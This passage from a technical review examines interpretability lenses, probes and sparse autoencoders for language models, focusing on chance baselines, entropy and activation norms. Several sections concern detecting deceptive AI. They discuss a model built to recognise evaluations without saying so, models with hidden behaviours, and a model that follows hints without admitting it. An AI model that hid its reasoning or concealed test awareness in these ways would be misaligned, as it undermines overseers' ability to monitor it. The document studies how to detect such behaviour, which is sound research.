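The next case is the curved functions inside an MLP. A common one, SiLU, multiplies its input x by a number s(x) between 0 and 1. At x = −2, s is about 0.12 and the output is about −0.24. The ordinary derivative there is about −0.09, which has the opposite sign from s. The R-lens uses s instead of the derivative, and s times the input is exactly the output.

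MLPs also multiply pairs of numbers. If the numbers are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but multiplying each number by the product's derivative with respect to it and adding the results gives 24. The R-lens halves both derivatives, so the total is 12.

With these changes, the matrix describes how much each part of the activation contributes to the output rather than the exact effect of a small change. Part of the original argument for the J-lens therefore no longer applies, so trust in the R-lens has to come from its results.

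Its developers used prompts with known intermediate concepts and counted how often the concept reached the top ten, averaged over layers. Averaging tests early layers better than giving full credit for a hit at any depth. The R-lens did better than the J-lens on every model except the smallest of each of two types, and its lead was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. A lens that reduces accumulated errors should help more in bigger, deeper models. But small models may also work out less in their early layers, which would produce the same pattern.

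The developers call fragments and unrelated words "trash tokens", and report far fewer of them in early layers. Examples from the J-lens include "euw", "zinho" and rows of asterisks. Relevant words also appeared earlier:

| Text at the position read | Word | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi", in a question about a capital | "Japan" | layer 2 | layer 14 |
| "Jordan", after "Michael" | "basketball" | layer 4 | layer 20 |
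| "aganst", a misspelling | "against" | layer 4, ranked first | never |
| "Verona" | "Italy" | around layer 5, ranked first | below 1,000th |

The J++-lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the version that averages Jacobians separately for clusters of activations, uses a similar backward pass. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used it to decode how fine-tuning had changed the weights of models with hidden behaviours. The J-lens rarely improved on the logit lens once the study combined all layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many of them. The J++-lens improved the result in all 12 settings. This supports the view that some of the noise comes from the J-lens itself, although the study decoded weights rather than activations. The J++-lens also learns from examples with known intermediate concepts, so the backward pass may not explain all of the improvement.

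### Does "Japan" at layer 2 refute emptiness?

The R-lens paper argues that the lens's success shows that the idea of empty early layers is "clearly false". The results refute the strongest version of that idea. If a different decoder turns a noisy readout into "basketball", at least some of the noise came from the original decoder.

But much of what the R-lens reads in early layers restates the current token or stays close to it. After "color" it gives a Chinese word meaning "of color", and after "fourth" it gives "fifth". A decoder that always echoed the current token would produce no trash tokens, but it would also reveal nothing that the model had computed. So fewer trash tokens suggest a cleaner decoder but are only weak evidence of intermediate reasoning.

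In most of the impressive examples, the decoded word is also closely associated with the token at which the lens reads it. "Sushi" is strongly associated with Japan in any sentence, and the model may store that association almost directly in the token's vector. The question asks for the capital of the country where sushi originated, but "Japan" might also appear at layer 2 in a sentence about lunch. Running the lens on such sentences would show whether the readout depends on the question. "Basketball" is better evidence of computation, because the model has to combine "Jordan" with "Michael" to find the right person, but it is still a stored fact about a name and not the result of several steps.

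A Chinese phrase meaning "what is this?", which appears at layer 6 during a two-step question, is harder to interpret. It resembles the phrases that *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* found in Qwen on ambiguous text. It might mark an early stage of interpretation or be a background token that the lens produces for many questions. Applying the lens to questions that need no intermediate step would help to distinguish these possibilities.

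The developers' intervention is stronger evidence. They took 30 two-step questions, removed the direction of the intermediate concept at the second-to-last prompt token, and sampled eight answers before and after. In most models, removing the R-lens's direction from the first half of the layers lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens's or the logit lens's. The exceptions were two smaller models that send each token through only some of their MLPs. This suggests that early layers hold something the model uses, but the larger drop could also mean that the R-lens's directions overlap more with other information. Removing the direction of an unrelated word would test for that.

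### What linear probes can find

A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations with known labels. Unlike a lens, it can learn any direction that separates the labels, even if no token's vector points that way. The R-lens's developers trained probes to distinguish ten items in a category, such as ten famous athletes, and recorded the earliest layer with at least 99% accuracy. The R-lens found the relevant words after that layer in most categories, but much closer to it than the J-lens did.

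The probes show that early activations differ from one athlete to another, but not that they contain the athletes' sports. The names alone may be enough to tell ten people apart, since ten distinct points in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually easy to separate. The developers call the comparison crude. For landmarks, the R-lens found the concept before the probe reached its target.

Some information may be unreadable by any linear decoder. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the tuned lens made content readable earlier than the logit lens did, but didn't close the gap between what linear and nonlinear methods could detect. An activation could contain information that only nonlinear methods detect and still fit the second explanation of Gurnee and colleagues, which concerns only content that a linear decoder can read.

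### Models that reuse their layers

Some models run the same layers several times before they answer. In these models, a hidden state can look like noise through one decoder and sensible through another.

Huginn-3.5B repeats a group of four layers and then uses two final layers to prepare its output. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) decoded its activations on 100 arithmetic questions with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which passes the activation through the two final layers before decoding it. After the fourth repeated layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits from the same activation. After the first repeated layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, and the coda lens gave "answer" and "clarification".

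Neither lens was better at every layer, so Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers must check a lens layer by layer. But the digits don't prove that the activation held a correct result. Huginn answered only 19% of such questions correctly, and a digit may only mean that the model is predicting a number. The coda lens also does some computing of its own.

Wang and Reid give a clearer case of content that a lens missed. They asked Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times, about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. A J-lens aimed at the model's final state gave punctuation throughout the first three runs. When they aimed a separate lens at the end of each run, they could read "Italy" from the second run onward. Training had made the end of every run readable through the unembedding. At the end of each run, the model turns its state into a form close to output words, and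 the next run converts it back. An averaged Jacobian could not carry "Italy" across the boundary between runs.

In Huginn, the readable region moved with the lens. On a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, the repetitions at which "Tokyo" ranked first depended on the lens's target:

| Lens aimed at | "Tokyo" ranks first at |
|---|---|
| repetition 4 | repetitions 2–3 |
| repetition 8 | repetition 7 |
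| repetition 12 | repetitions 10–11 |
| end of the model | repetitions 14–15 |

Someone with only the last lens would conclude that the model finds the answer near the end, but another lens reads it by the third repetition. Wang and Reid's counts of active concepts also seemed to rise with depth when they used four lenses. With a lens for every repetition, the counts were roughly level through the middle of the model. The rise had come from unequal distances between the activations and the lenses' targets.

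This remedy can't be applied in quite the same way to ordinary models, because training has matched their unembedding only to the last layer. A researcher can aim a J-lens at a nearer layer, but the state there may itself be unreadable. The results from Ouro show that a J-lens can return noise where a concept is present, but they can't show how often this happens in the early layers of a model such as Claude.

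## How many plausible words would chance alone produce?

A lens gives a separate readout for every layer at every position in a text, which makes a grid of readouts. The interactive viewer in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows the top token in each cell and tracks the rank of selected words across the grid. A researcher who searches such a grid for signs of deception, for example, will often find a word that fits. The researcher needs to know how many fitting words the same search would find by chance to judge whether that word means anything.

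### The size of the search

Suppose that a model has 60 layers, the text has 200 positions, and the researcher reads the top ten tokens in every cell. That makes 60 × 200 × 10 = 120,000 slots. Suppose also that 50 of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary would count as relevant, such as "lie", "trick" and "hide". If every token were equally likely to fill each slot, the expected number of hits would be

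120,000 × 50 / 128,000 ≈ 47

The researcher could therefore collect 47 relevant words from readouts that contain only noise. Even a single word chosen in advance would have a 61% chance of appearing somewhere in the grid. A narrower search reduces these figures quickly:

| Where the researcher looks | Slots | Expected hits for one word | Expected hits for 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, 200 positions | 120,000 | 0.94 | 47 |
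| 25 layers, 200 positions | 50,000 | 0.39 | 20 |
| 25 layers, one position | 250 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| one layer, one position | 10 | 0.00008 | 0.004 |

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, calculated a chance rate for Concept Lens, which extends the J-lens and the R-lens to concepts of several tokens, such as "black hole". They used 2,400 prompts with a known intermediate concept and checked whether it reached the top ten at any layer in a preset band of middle layers. A random ranking would put the concept there on 0.14% to 0.33% of prompts, depending on the model. With Concept Lens, it reached the top ten on 80% to 99% of prompts when the researchers added the right concept to the list of candidates, and on 23% to 62% when the method generated the candidates itself. Random ranking cannot explain these results, mainly because the search was so narrow.

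### Chance hits are uneven

The figure of 47 assumes that every token is equally likely to appear, but background tokens appear far more often than others. If one of the 50 relevant words reaches the top ten in 5% of cells whatever the text, it adds 600 hits. Long rows in the unembedding have a similar effect. In the random model, if one of the 50 words had a row 1.5 times as long as the rest, the expected total would rise from 47 to about 116. If all 50 words are rare in the background, the true figure will be lower than 47.

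A count can therefore be far above uniform chance and still be weak evidence about the text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* scores a lens by counting every cell in which a word for the intermediate concept reaches the top ten. On Qwen3-8B, the average count was 18.7 for the ordinary J-lens and 22.1 for a version built from the 20% of position pairs with the largest Jacobians. The results table includes no chance baseline. For a prompt of 20 tokens, uniform chance would give about 0.05 cells per word, so it can't explain either count. But the new version could score higher than the ordinary lens simply because it ranks these words higher on every prompt. Counting how often each prompt's concept appears in the readouts of the other prompts would test this.

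Neighbouring cells are also related, because each layer only adds an update to the vector it receives and nearby positions often share a topic. The expected number of hits is still 47, but the actual number varies much more. If every chance hit spread over a block of 4 layers and 3 positions, hits would come in groups of 12, with about four groups per grid on average. About 10% of grids would then have 84 or more hits, which would almost never happen if hits were independent. A block of 12 also looks more convincing than 12 scattered words, even though it comes from a single chance hit.

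### Fixing the search in advance

The calculation also assumes the researcher chose the 50 words before looking. Someone who reads the grid first and then decides what it is about has many more chances to find a match. Suppose the researcher would have been equally interested in any of 20 topics, such as deception, fear or being tested, each with its own list of 50 words. The average topic gets 47 hits, but the topic with the most hits typically gets about 60, even if the hits are independent. The researcher would naturally report that topic and could easily forget the other 19.

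Choosing which layers and positions to read, and how far down the list to go, creates the same problem. A researcher should fix these choices before looking at the readouts, or make them on one set of texts and test them on another. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies the J-lens to a model built to recognise tests without mentioning them. It scores lists of words by their total log-probability, averaged over layers 24 to 58. That range comes from the depths at which Gurnee and colleagues had found the lens to work in Claude, so the labels in the new data could not influence it. The lists include one about evaluation and a control, both based on that earlier study.

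The study compares 22 such readouts. If each had a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, we would expect about one to pass. Brain researchers have had this problem too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time did not correct for the number of places tested in the salmon's brain, so it found some whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures.

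### What probing studies learned

Researchers who train probes have dealt with false positives for longer than users of the J-lens have. A probe can score well either because the activations contain the information or because the probe itself has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a way to measure the probe's own contribution in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels.

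For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it for all occurrences of that word. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's slightly higher accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's accuracy.

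Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the current word, which helps the probe memorise. Comparing lenses or layers by counting hits can mislead in the same way.

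Later work questioned whether the control task measures what it should. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task, so the best solution is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompting-based probe that scored 74.48% on the control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. An activation that identifies the current word may be enough to recover any label attached to that word, even a random one.

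A probe can also be selective without revealing anything the model has computed. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained probes on Gemma 3 1B to tell positive adjectives from negative ones. The probes classified every test example correctly at layer 0, before the model had done any processing. Shuffling the labels lowered their accuracy sharply, so they weren't just fitting noise. The input vectors of words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" were already similar.

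Leung then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Neither the adjective nor "not" alone was enough to give the answer. Accuracy was now exactly 50% at layer 0 and rose to 100% by layer 8. The R-lens's early "Japan" at the token "sushi" lacks this kind of evidence, and the word may come straight from the input.

### Random networks can look interpretable

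Sparse autoencoders raise a problem closer to that of the lenses, because they also describe activations using a very large list of candidates. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions chosen from a dictionary of tens of thousands. Researchers hope each direction, called a feature, stands for one concept. To check, they often have a language model write an explanation of a feature, then test whether a model can use that explanation to predict where the feature is active.

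In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings. They fell close to chance only in a control that gave the trained model fresh random vectors in place of its input tokens. The random networks had learned nothing, but they still passed on which word they had received, and a feature that is active on a single word is easy to explain.

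However, features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while features in the random models kept responding to only one or a few. The scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the scores separated trained and random one-layer models well. The study therefore shows that a high average score is weak evidence of learned concepts, not that sparse autoencoders find none.

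*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and introduced randomness into the autoencoder. The random baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. Scores were also close for detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and for editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

The strongest baseline was partly trained, however. Each direction could move during training as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. That allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with some learned direction. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves room for a great deal of learning. A stricter baseline, which froze the random weights that determine when a feature is active, did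 much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

### What carries over to lenses

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a trained classifier can memorise. They would reveal little about the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens, which are never trained on examples that give "Mars" as the right word for a prompt. The J++-lens is trained on such examples, so a researcher could train a copy of it with the known concepts randomly reassigned and subtract the copy's score from the original's.

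A researcher can also fit the decoder to the expected words by hand, without changing any parameters. This happens when they try several layers, list lengths and background corrections, then keep the combination that produces the most expected words.

Large vocabularies have the same problem as large feature dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens offers even more candidates, and because its entries already have names, a chance match comes with an interpretation. The results from random networks also apply, since a lens can return the input token, or a word close to it, without any learned computation.

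### Null baselines

A null baseline repeats the same measurement where there is nothing to find. Each baseline below removes a different possible source of real content, so a readout that passes one still needs to be tested against the others.

| Null baseline | What stays the same | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal norm | the decoder | words that the decoder gives for almost any vector |
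| Shuffled positions | the readouts, but not their places | an apparent link between a word and a place in the text |
| Matched prompts without the concept | topic, wording and length | words that the topic or format brings up |
| Matched foil words | the readouts and the type of word | hits that come from frequent tokens or long rows |
| Randomly initialised model | architecture and vocabulary | words that the input token supplies without learned computation |
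| Constant guess | the scoring and the correct answers | a high score from answers that are common in the test |

Equal norm matters most when a researcher adds a random direction to an activation, as in intervention experiments, because a lens that only decodes the direction removes its length. It matters more that the random vectors resemble real activations, which have much larger components in some directions than in others. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of models' explanations of their own behaviour, draws random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. For a lens, adding the layer's average activation would also make sense, because that average produces many of the background tokens.

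Shuffling positions within a text tests whether a word appears in the right places, for example near the sentence about a threat. It leaves the total number of hits unchanged, so testing whether the word appears too often requires comparing different texts. A shuffle can also remove patterns other than the one being tested, which makes the chance baseline too easy to beat. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The study therefore added a control that shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where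 perfect separation scores 1.

Matched prompts should differ as little as possible apart from the concept. For the planet prompt, a researcher could change "fourth" to "third" and see whether "Mars" still appears. Gong and colleagues compared the same phrase in a sarcastic and a sincere conversation. In Llama-3.1-8B, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd in the sarcastic conversation and 4,930th in the sincere one. The phrase was identical in both, so it can't have produced the difference alone, though other words in the conversation might have.

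A reader's comment on *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes a larger test of this sort. The reader applied a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to a model that sometimes follows hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour. On matching prompts without hints, which kept the labels of the prompts they replaced, it scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659. The reader calls this chance level, but the interval lies slightly above 0.5, the usual score for guessing in such tests. A simple method that only counted words in the text scored 0.690, and the lens did not beat it by the margin the reader had set in advance. The test gives some evidence against the false positives that the review expected, but it doesn't show that the lens adds much to reading the transcript.

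Foil words test the word list instead of the text. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how the unembedding develops during training, matched each category of words with random tokens of similar frequency, length and row norm. The tokens also had to agree on such details as whether they begin with a space. A lens user can count how often lists of foils reach the top ten in the same grid. With B lists, a common formula for the p-value, the probability of doing at least this well by chance, is

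p = (1 + number of foil lists that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

Suppose that the 50 words about deception get 90 hits, almost twice the uniform figure, and that 3 of 20 foil lists get 90 or more. Then p = 4/21, or about 0.19, which is weak evidence. With 20 lists, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Testing each of 60 layers separately, with the usual correction for 60 tests, would take at least 1,199 foil lists. Comparing the deception list's result at its best layer with each foil list's result at its own best layer requires far fewer.

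A randomly initialised baseline model should keep the original input vectors and unembedding and randomise only the layers between them. If the unembedding were also random, the decoded tokens would be meaningless, and any real lens would beat the baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used a baseline of this kind to test whether Pythia-160M represents where places are. A probe could explain about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates from the input vectors alone, and about 38% after those vectors had passed through random layers. The trained model's later layers did better, but comparing them with random guessing would have made the improvement look much larger. In another test, probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but none beat probes on 100 random copies of the model by a statistically significant margin.

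Any baseline has to search as widely as the researcher did. In a pilot project on Qwen2.5-1.5B, researchers decoded the output weights of individual neurons through the model's output vocabulary and looked for programming idioms. They found matches for all 13 idioms, while 500 random directions produced none. But they had searched about 396,000 candidates. When they drew random directions on the same scale, the real neurons did only 0.7 to 1.8 times as well as the random directions.

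### When "French" is always a good answer

The same project shows why the baselines should include a constant guess. To extract facts from the model, such as a person's native language, the researchers learned a linear operation for each of six relations. Each operation turned the activation for a person or place into a prediction of the answer, which they matched to the nearest of 16,648 known people, places and other entries. This method is not a vocabulary lens, and decoding the predictions with the logit lens worked at most 2% of the time.

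Before accepting an answer, the project also required that a large database of facts link the person to that answer by at least two independent routes, with the relation itself hidden. For native languages, all 55 accepted answers were correct.

The researchers later proposed "French" as everyone's language. The gate accepted this answer 63 times, and it was right in 88.9% of those cases. When they proposed "United States" as everyone's citizenship, the gate accepted it 86 times, and it was right in 66.3% of those cases. The gate checked whether a person had links to France or the United States, and people with such links often do speak French or hold US citizenship. The researchers could therefore have obtained most of the perfect score without looking at any activations. Once they included these baselines, none of the six relations met the standards they had set in advance.

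A smaller effect remained when the researchers excluded the most common answers. They ran the method on 62,000 people and places, and it produced 696 accepted facts. It produced only 32 when given the activation of the wrong person or place, and 1 when given a random direction, so the activations contributed something specific. The accuracy of the 696 facts is less certain, because the researchers sampled 400 and outside sources covered only 107 of them. Of those 107, 90.7% were correct.

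## Do low entropy and a large norm mark real content?

Neither low entropy nor a large norm reliably marks real content, though both are available without the extra measurements that null baselines need. Lincroft and colleagues describe the usual display of a grid of readouts as a heatmap in which each cell shows the top token and either its probability, its rank or the readout's entropy. Entropy depends heavily on the decoder, so a low value does not by itself show that the decoder has found something definite. A large activation norm may have nothing to do with the text, so it does not by itself show that the model represents something strongly. The most useful norm is that of the activation's component along the token's direction, and it is useful only when compared with chance.

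### Entropy as a number of candidates

Entropy is easier to interpret after conversion into an effective number of candidates:

N = exp(H)

This formula uses natural logarithms. With entropy in bits, it becomes N = 2^H. A readout that splits its probability evenly among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits, so N = 8. The toy distribution of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 has an entropy of 0.64 bits, which corresponds to about 1.6 candidates.

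Suppose a researcher discards every readout with more than 20 effective candidates. This removes flat readouts, in which the top token may have a probability of one in a thousand and barely beat the runner-up. Many of these are noise, so the cutoff helps, but it can also keep false readouts and discard real ones.

A biased decoder can be confidently wrong. Suppose it gives "the" a probability of 90% whatever the text, and divides the other 10% evenly among 100,000 tokens. Its entropy is 2.1 bits, or 4.4 candidates, so every readout passes the cutoff, although none depends on the activation. The early tuned lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes close to this, because its output comes almost entirely from its learned constant. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that language models trained to answer questions about activations could also name the wrong concept with low entropy.

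An activation that holds several concepts can have the opposite problem. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude comma-separated lists of words. After only the word "shark", the J-lens readout included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When a list was drawn from one category, nearly all of the category's 80 words, including words the model had not yet read, soon reached the top 25 in at least one middle layer.

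If a readout divided its probability evenly among 80 animals, each would get 1.25% and the entropy would be 6.3 bits. The cutoff would discard the readout even though it correctly identifies the category. However, no single animal would deserve much confidence.

Even one concept can count as several candidates. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) decoded the difference between the activations for two closely matched prompts, one about reading a novel and the other about watching a lecture. At layer 28 of the small open model Phi-2, the top three tokens on the novel side were "readers", "Readers" and "reader". If those three shared the probability equally, N would be 3.

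### What entropy profiles show

In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) tracked the entropy of logit-lens readouts through the layers of 12 models. They call this curve an entropy profile. They interpret rising entropy as the model adding candidates for the next token, and falling entropy as the model discarding them.

To support this, they counted the most likely tokens that together hold 60% of the probability. In four models, changes in this count from one layer to the next had a rank correlation of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in entropy. That is weaker support than it seems, because both quantities measure how widely the probability is spread. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor would tend to raise both without changing how the tokens rank. Neighbouring layers also shared many of these tokens, which could reflect either gradual selection or background tokens that persist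 across layers.

Entropy profiles across layers differ between model families. In GPT models, entropy averaged over 32 generated tokens starts high and gradually falls. In Llama models, it starts low, rises and stays high through many middle layers, and is low again at the end. Models of different sizes within a family have similar profiles when plotted against relative depth.

A single cutoff would therefore have opposite effects in the two families. In a Llama model, it would tend to keep readouts from the first layers, where the logit lens is least reliable, and discard those from the middle layers, where intermediate concepts are more likely to appear. Layers with high entropy can also be important to the model's answers. When Ali and colleagues skipped the layer with the largest rise in entropy, the Llama models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to chance.

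Ali and colleagues also used a simple classifier to predict, from the entropy profiles alone, whether Gemma-2-2B was continuing a story, counting its words or identifying its main idea. Using entropies from every layer, the classifier scored about 90, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. With only the first, middle or last layer, it scored between 68 and 79. A similar classifier scored 67 to 74 at separating correct from incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. *TriLens* (2026) also uses entropies from every layer to detect hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact.

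These results show that whole profiles carry information about what a model is doing, but not that a low-entropy readout names something in the activation. Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens hold the probability. Ali and colleagues consider this an advantage for their purpose, since the tokens in a vocabulary have no natural order, but it also means that a readout of the wrong word can have the same low entropy as a readout of the right one.

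### Why one cutoff does not fit every layer

The random model gives the entropy that a decoder would produce by chance. Suppose that an activation points in a random direction and the logits have a standard deviation of r. The logarithm of softmax's denominator is then about ln V + r²/2, where V is the number of tokens. Softmax favours high logits, so the average logit, weighted by probability, is r² instead of zero. Entropy is the first quantity minus the second:

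H ≈ ln V − r²/2, so N ≈ V · e^{−r²/2}

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a meaningless readout has about 78,000 effective candidates at r = 1 and about 1,400 at r = 3. The formula fails for larger r, and at r = 10 only a handful remain. A cutoff of 20 effective candidates would therefore reject meaningless readouts at r = 1 and r = 3 but accept most of them at r = 10.

The spread of the logits varies between models. It also varies between layers, because normalisation shrinks the part of an activation that affects the logits when much of the activation lies in directions that barely affect them. The decoder matters too, as Gupta and colleagues showed by comparing the tuned lens with the logit lens in early layers. A researcher therefore needs a separate entropy cutoff for each layer and decoder. To set one, the researcher can decode many random vectors that resemble the layer's activations,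 then accept only readouts with lower entropy than, say, 99% of the random vectors' readouts.

### Divergence from the background

Even a carefully chosen entropy cutoff would accept the decoder that always returns "the". A better measure is how far a readout differs from the decoder's background readout at the same layer:

D = Σ_v q(v) log₂ [q(v) / b(v)]

This is the KL divergence between the readout q and the background b. If the background were uniform, D would equal log₂ V − H, and an entropy cutoff would be equivalent to a divergence cutoff. Real decoders are biased towards some tokens, so the two cutoffs can differ.

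The table applies both measures to four invented readouts. The background is the decoder that gives "the" a 90% probability and spreads the other 10% evenly over 100,000 tokens.

| Readout | Entropy (bits) | Effective candidates | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the background itself | 2.1 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 80 animal words, equally likely | 6.3 | 80 | 13.6 |
| 100,000 tokens other than "the", equally likely | 16.6 | 100,000 | 3.3 |
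| "vah" at 90%, "the" at 10% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 17.5 |

A cutoff of 20 candidates keeps the background and "vah" but discards the animals. Requiring a divergence of at least 5 bits keeps the animals and discards the background and the flat readout. Scoring each token against the background separately can push rare fragments to the top. The divergence D avoids this because it weights every token by its probability in the readout, so a fragment with a probability of one in ten million adds almost nothing.

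The word "vah" still passes the divergence measure, since a confident but meaningless word also differs from the background. Answers that appear too early and echoes of unusual input words would pass too. Divergence shows that the readout depends on this particular activation, but not that the top word describes it.

### Three different norms

"Norm" here can mean the length of the whole activation (‖h‖), the length of the activation's component along a token's direction (‖h‖ cos θ), or the length of that token's row in the unembedding matrix (‖w‖).

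The final normalisation removes the length of the whole activation, so that length has no effect on the readout. A researcher could measure it before normalisation and use it to filter out activations with little content, but this fails at the beginning of a text, where an activation can be long without containing much.

### Long activations at the start of a text

In Phi-2, Tuomi measured a norm of 941 at the first token in layer 8, compared with about 45 at other positions. Such large norms come from a few extremely large coordinates, called massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in LLaMA2-7B they first appear in the output of layer 2. From layer 3 onward, the two tokens that carry them act as attention sinks, receiving most of the attention.

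*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary produce massive activations when they come first. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. That map turns the token's vector towards a direction that triggers the massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the residual stream then carries these large values through the middle layers at roughly the same size.

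*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that after this growth, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every input. A lens should therefore give nearly the same readout at that position for every text. A filter that selects activations by large norm would pick this position almost every time.

Some researchers instead leave out activations with large norms. Nanda's group, in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, skipped the first four tokens of each passage, and Gurnee and colleagues considered dropping positions with unusually large norms. Both rules were meant for building a lens, not for deciding which readouts to trust.

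Skipping the first position loses little information from the readouts because its vector barely depends on the text. Dropping every activation with a large norm is riskier. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* finds that full stops and line breaks can develop massive activations in a similar way, when attention heads at those positions attend mostly to the position itself. But Gurnee and colleagues looked for associations and planned rhymes at full stops and line breaks, and Nanda's group saw Chinese phrases about interpretation there. It would be safer to compare the readouts at large-norm positions across unrelated texts, and to drop a position only if its readout stays the same.

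### When a longer vector says less

Tuomi's comparisons of matched prompts show the same problem without massive activations at the position being read. When both prompts ended in "dull", the difference between the activations for the novel prompt and the lecture prompt had a norm of only 3 to 5 at layer 1. By layer 4, this difference decoded to "novels" and "literary" on one side and "seminar" and "attendees" on the other. When one prompt ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", the norm at layer 1 was about 30, but the decoded tokens were mostly word endings such as "ers" and "ly", and the topic became visible only in the last layers.

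Capitalization caused a similar problem. Changing "The hot dog was" to "the hot dog was" produced a difference that had a norm of about 40 at layer 20 and decoded to fragments such as "NEY" and "ENE". The difference between "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" had a norm of about 68 and decoded to food words. When Tuomi compared "The hot dog was" with "the cold dog was", the mismatch in capitalization pushed the best food word from near the top of the list to around twelfth place. A large norm can therefore come from spelling or position and hide a smaller part that carries the meaning.

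### The part that points towards the token

The norm of the component along a token's direction is more relevant, because it measures how much of the vector supports that word. Its raw length still grows with the whole vector, so Tuomi uses its share of the vector's squared length:

f = cos² θ

To count as more than a chance match, the share has to exceed a bar that depends on the vocabulary size V and the width d:

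f* = 2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V))

The threshold for Phi-2 is 0.89%. For a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it would be 0.6% at a width of 4,096 and 0.3% at a width of 8,192. This threshold is slightly stricter than the share at which real content ties with the best chance match in the random model.

In the hot dog comparison, the share for "delicious" at the word "was" reached 1.9% by layer 24, about twice the threshold. At the word "dog", "fried" ranked first in layer 5 with a share of only 0.6%. Tuomi's explanation is that a long row can raise a token's rank. If its row is 22% longer, a token with a share of 0.6% gets the same logit as one with a share of 0.89%.

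But "fried" was not simply a false reading. A linear probe trained on other food and animal nouns classified the "dog" in "hot dog" as food with a probability of 1.00. The activation did distinguish food from animals, but the share was too small for the readout alone to count as evidence. A token below the bar may be right by luck or because it reflects weak but real content, and falling below the bar doesn't show which.

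Averaging several comparisons can lift weak content over the bar. Tuomi compared "hot dog" with five other phrases, including "angry dog" and "old dog", and averaged the differences. This kept the shared food component and partly cancelled the unrelated parts, which would shrink by a factor of √n over n comparisons if they were independent. In Pythia-1.4B, the highest-ranked food word at "dog" moved from rank 17 to rank 3, and its share rose to about 1.3 times the bar. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rank improved from 60 to 20, but the share stayed below the bar.

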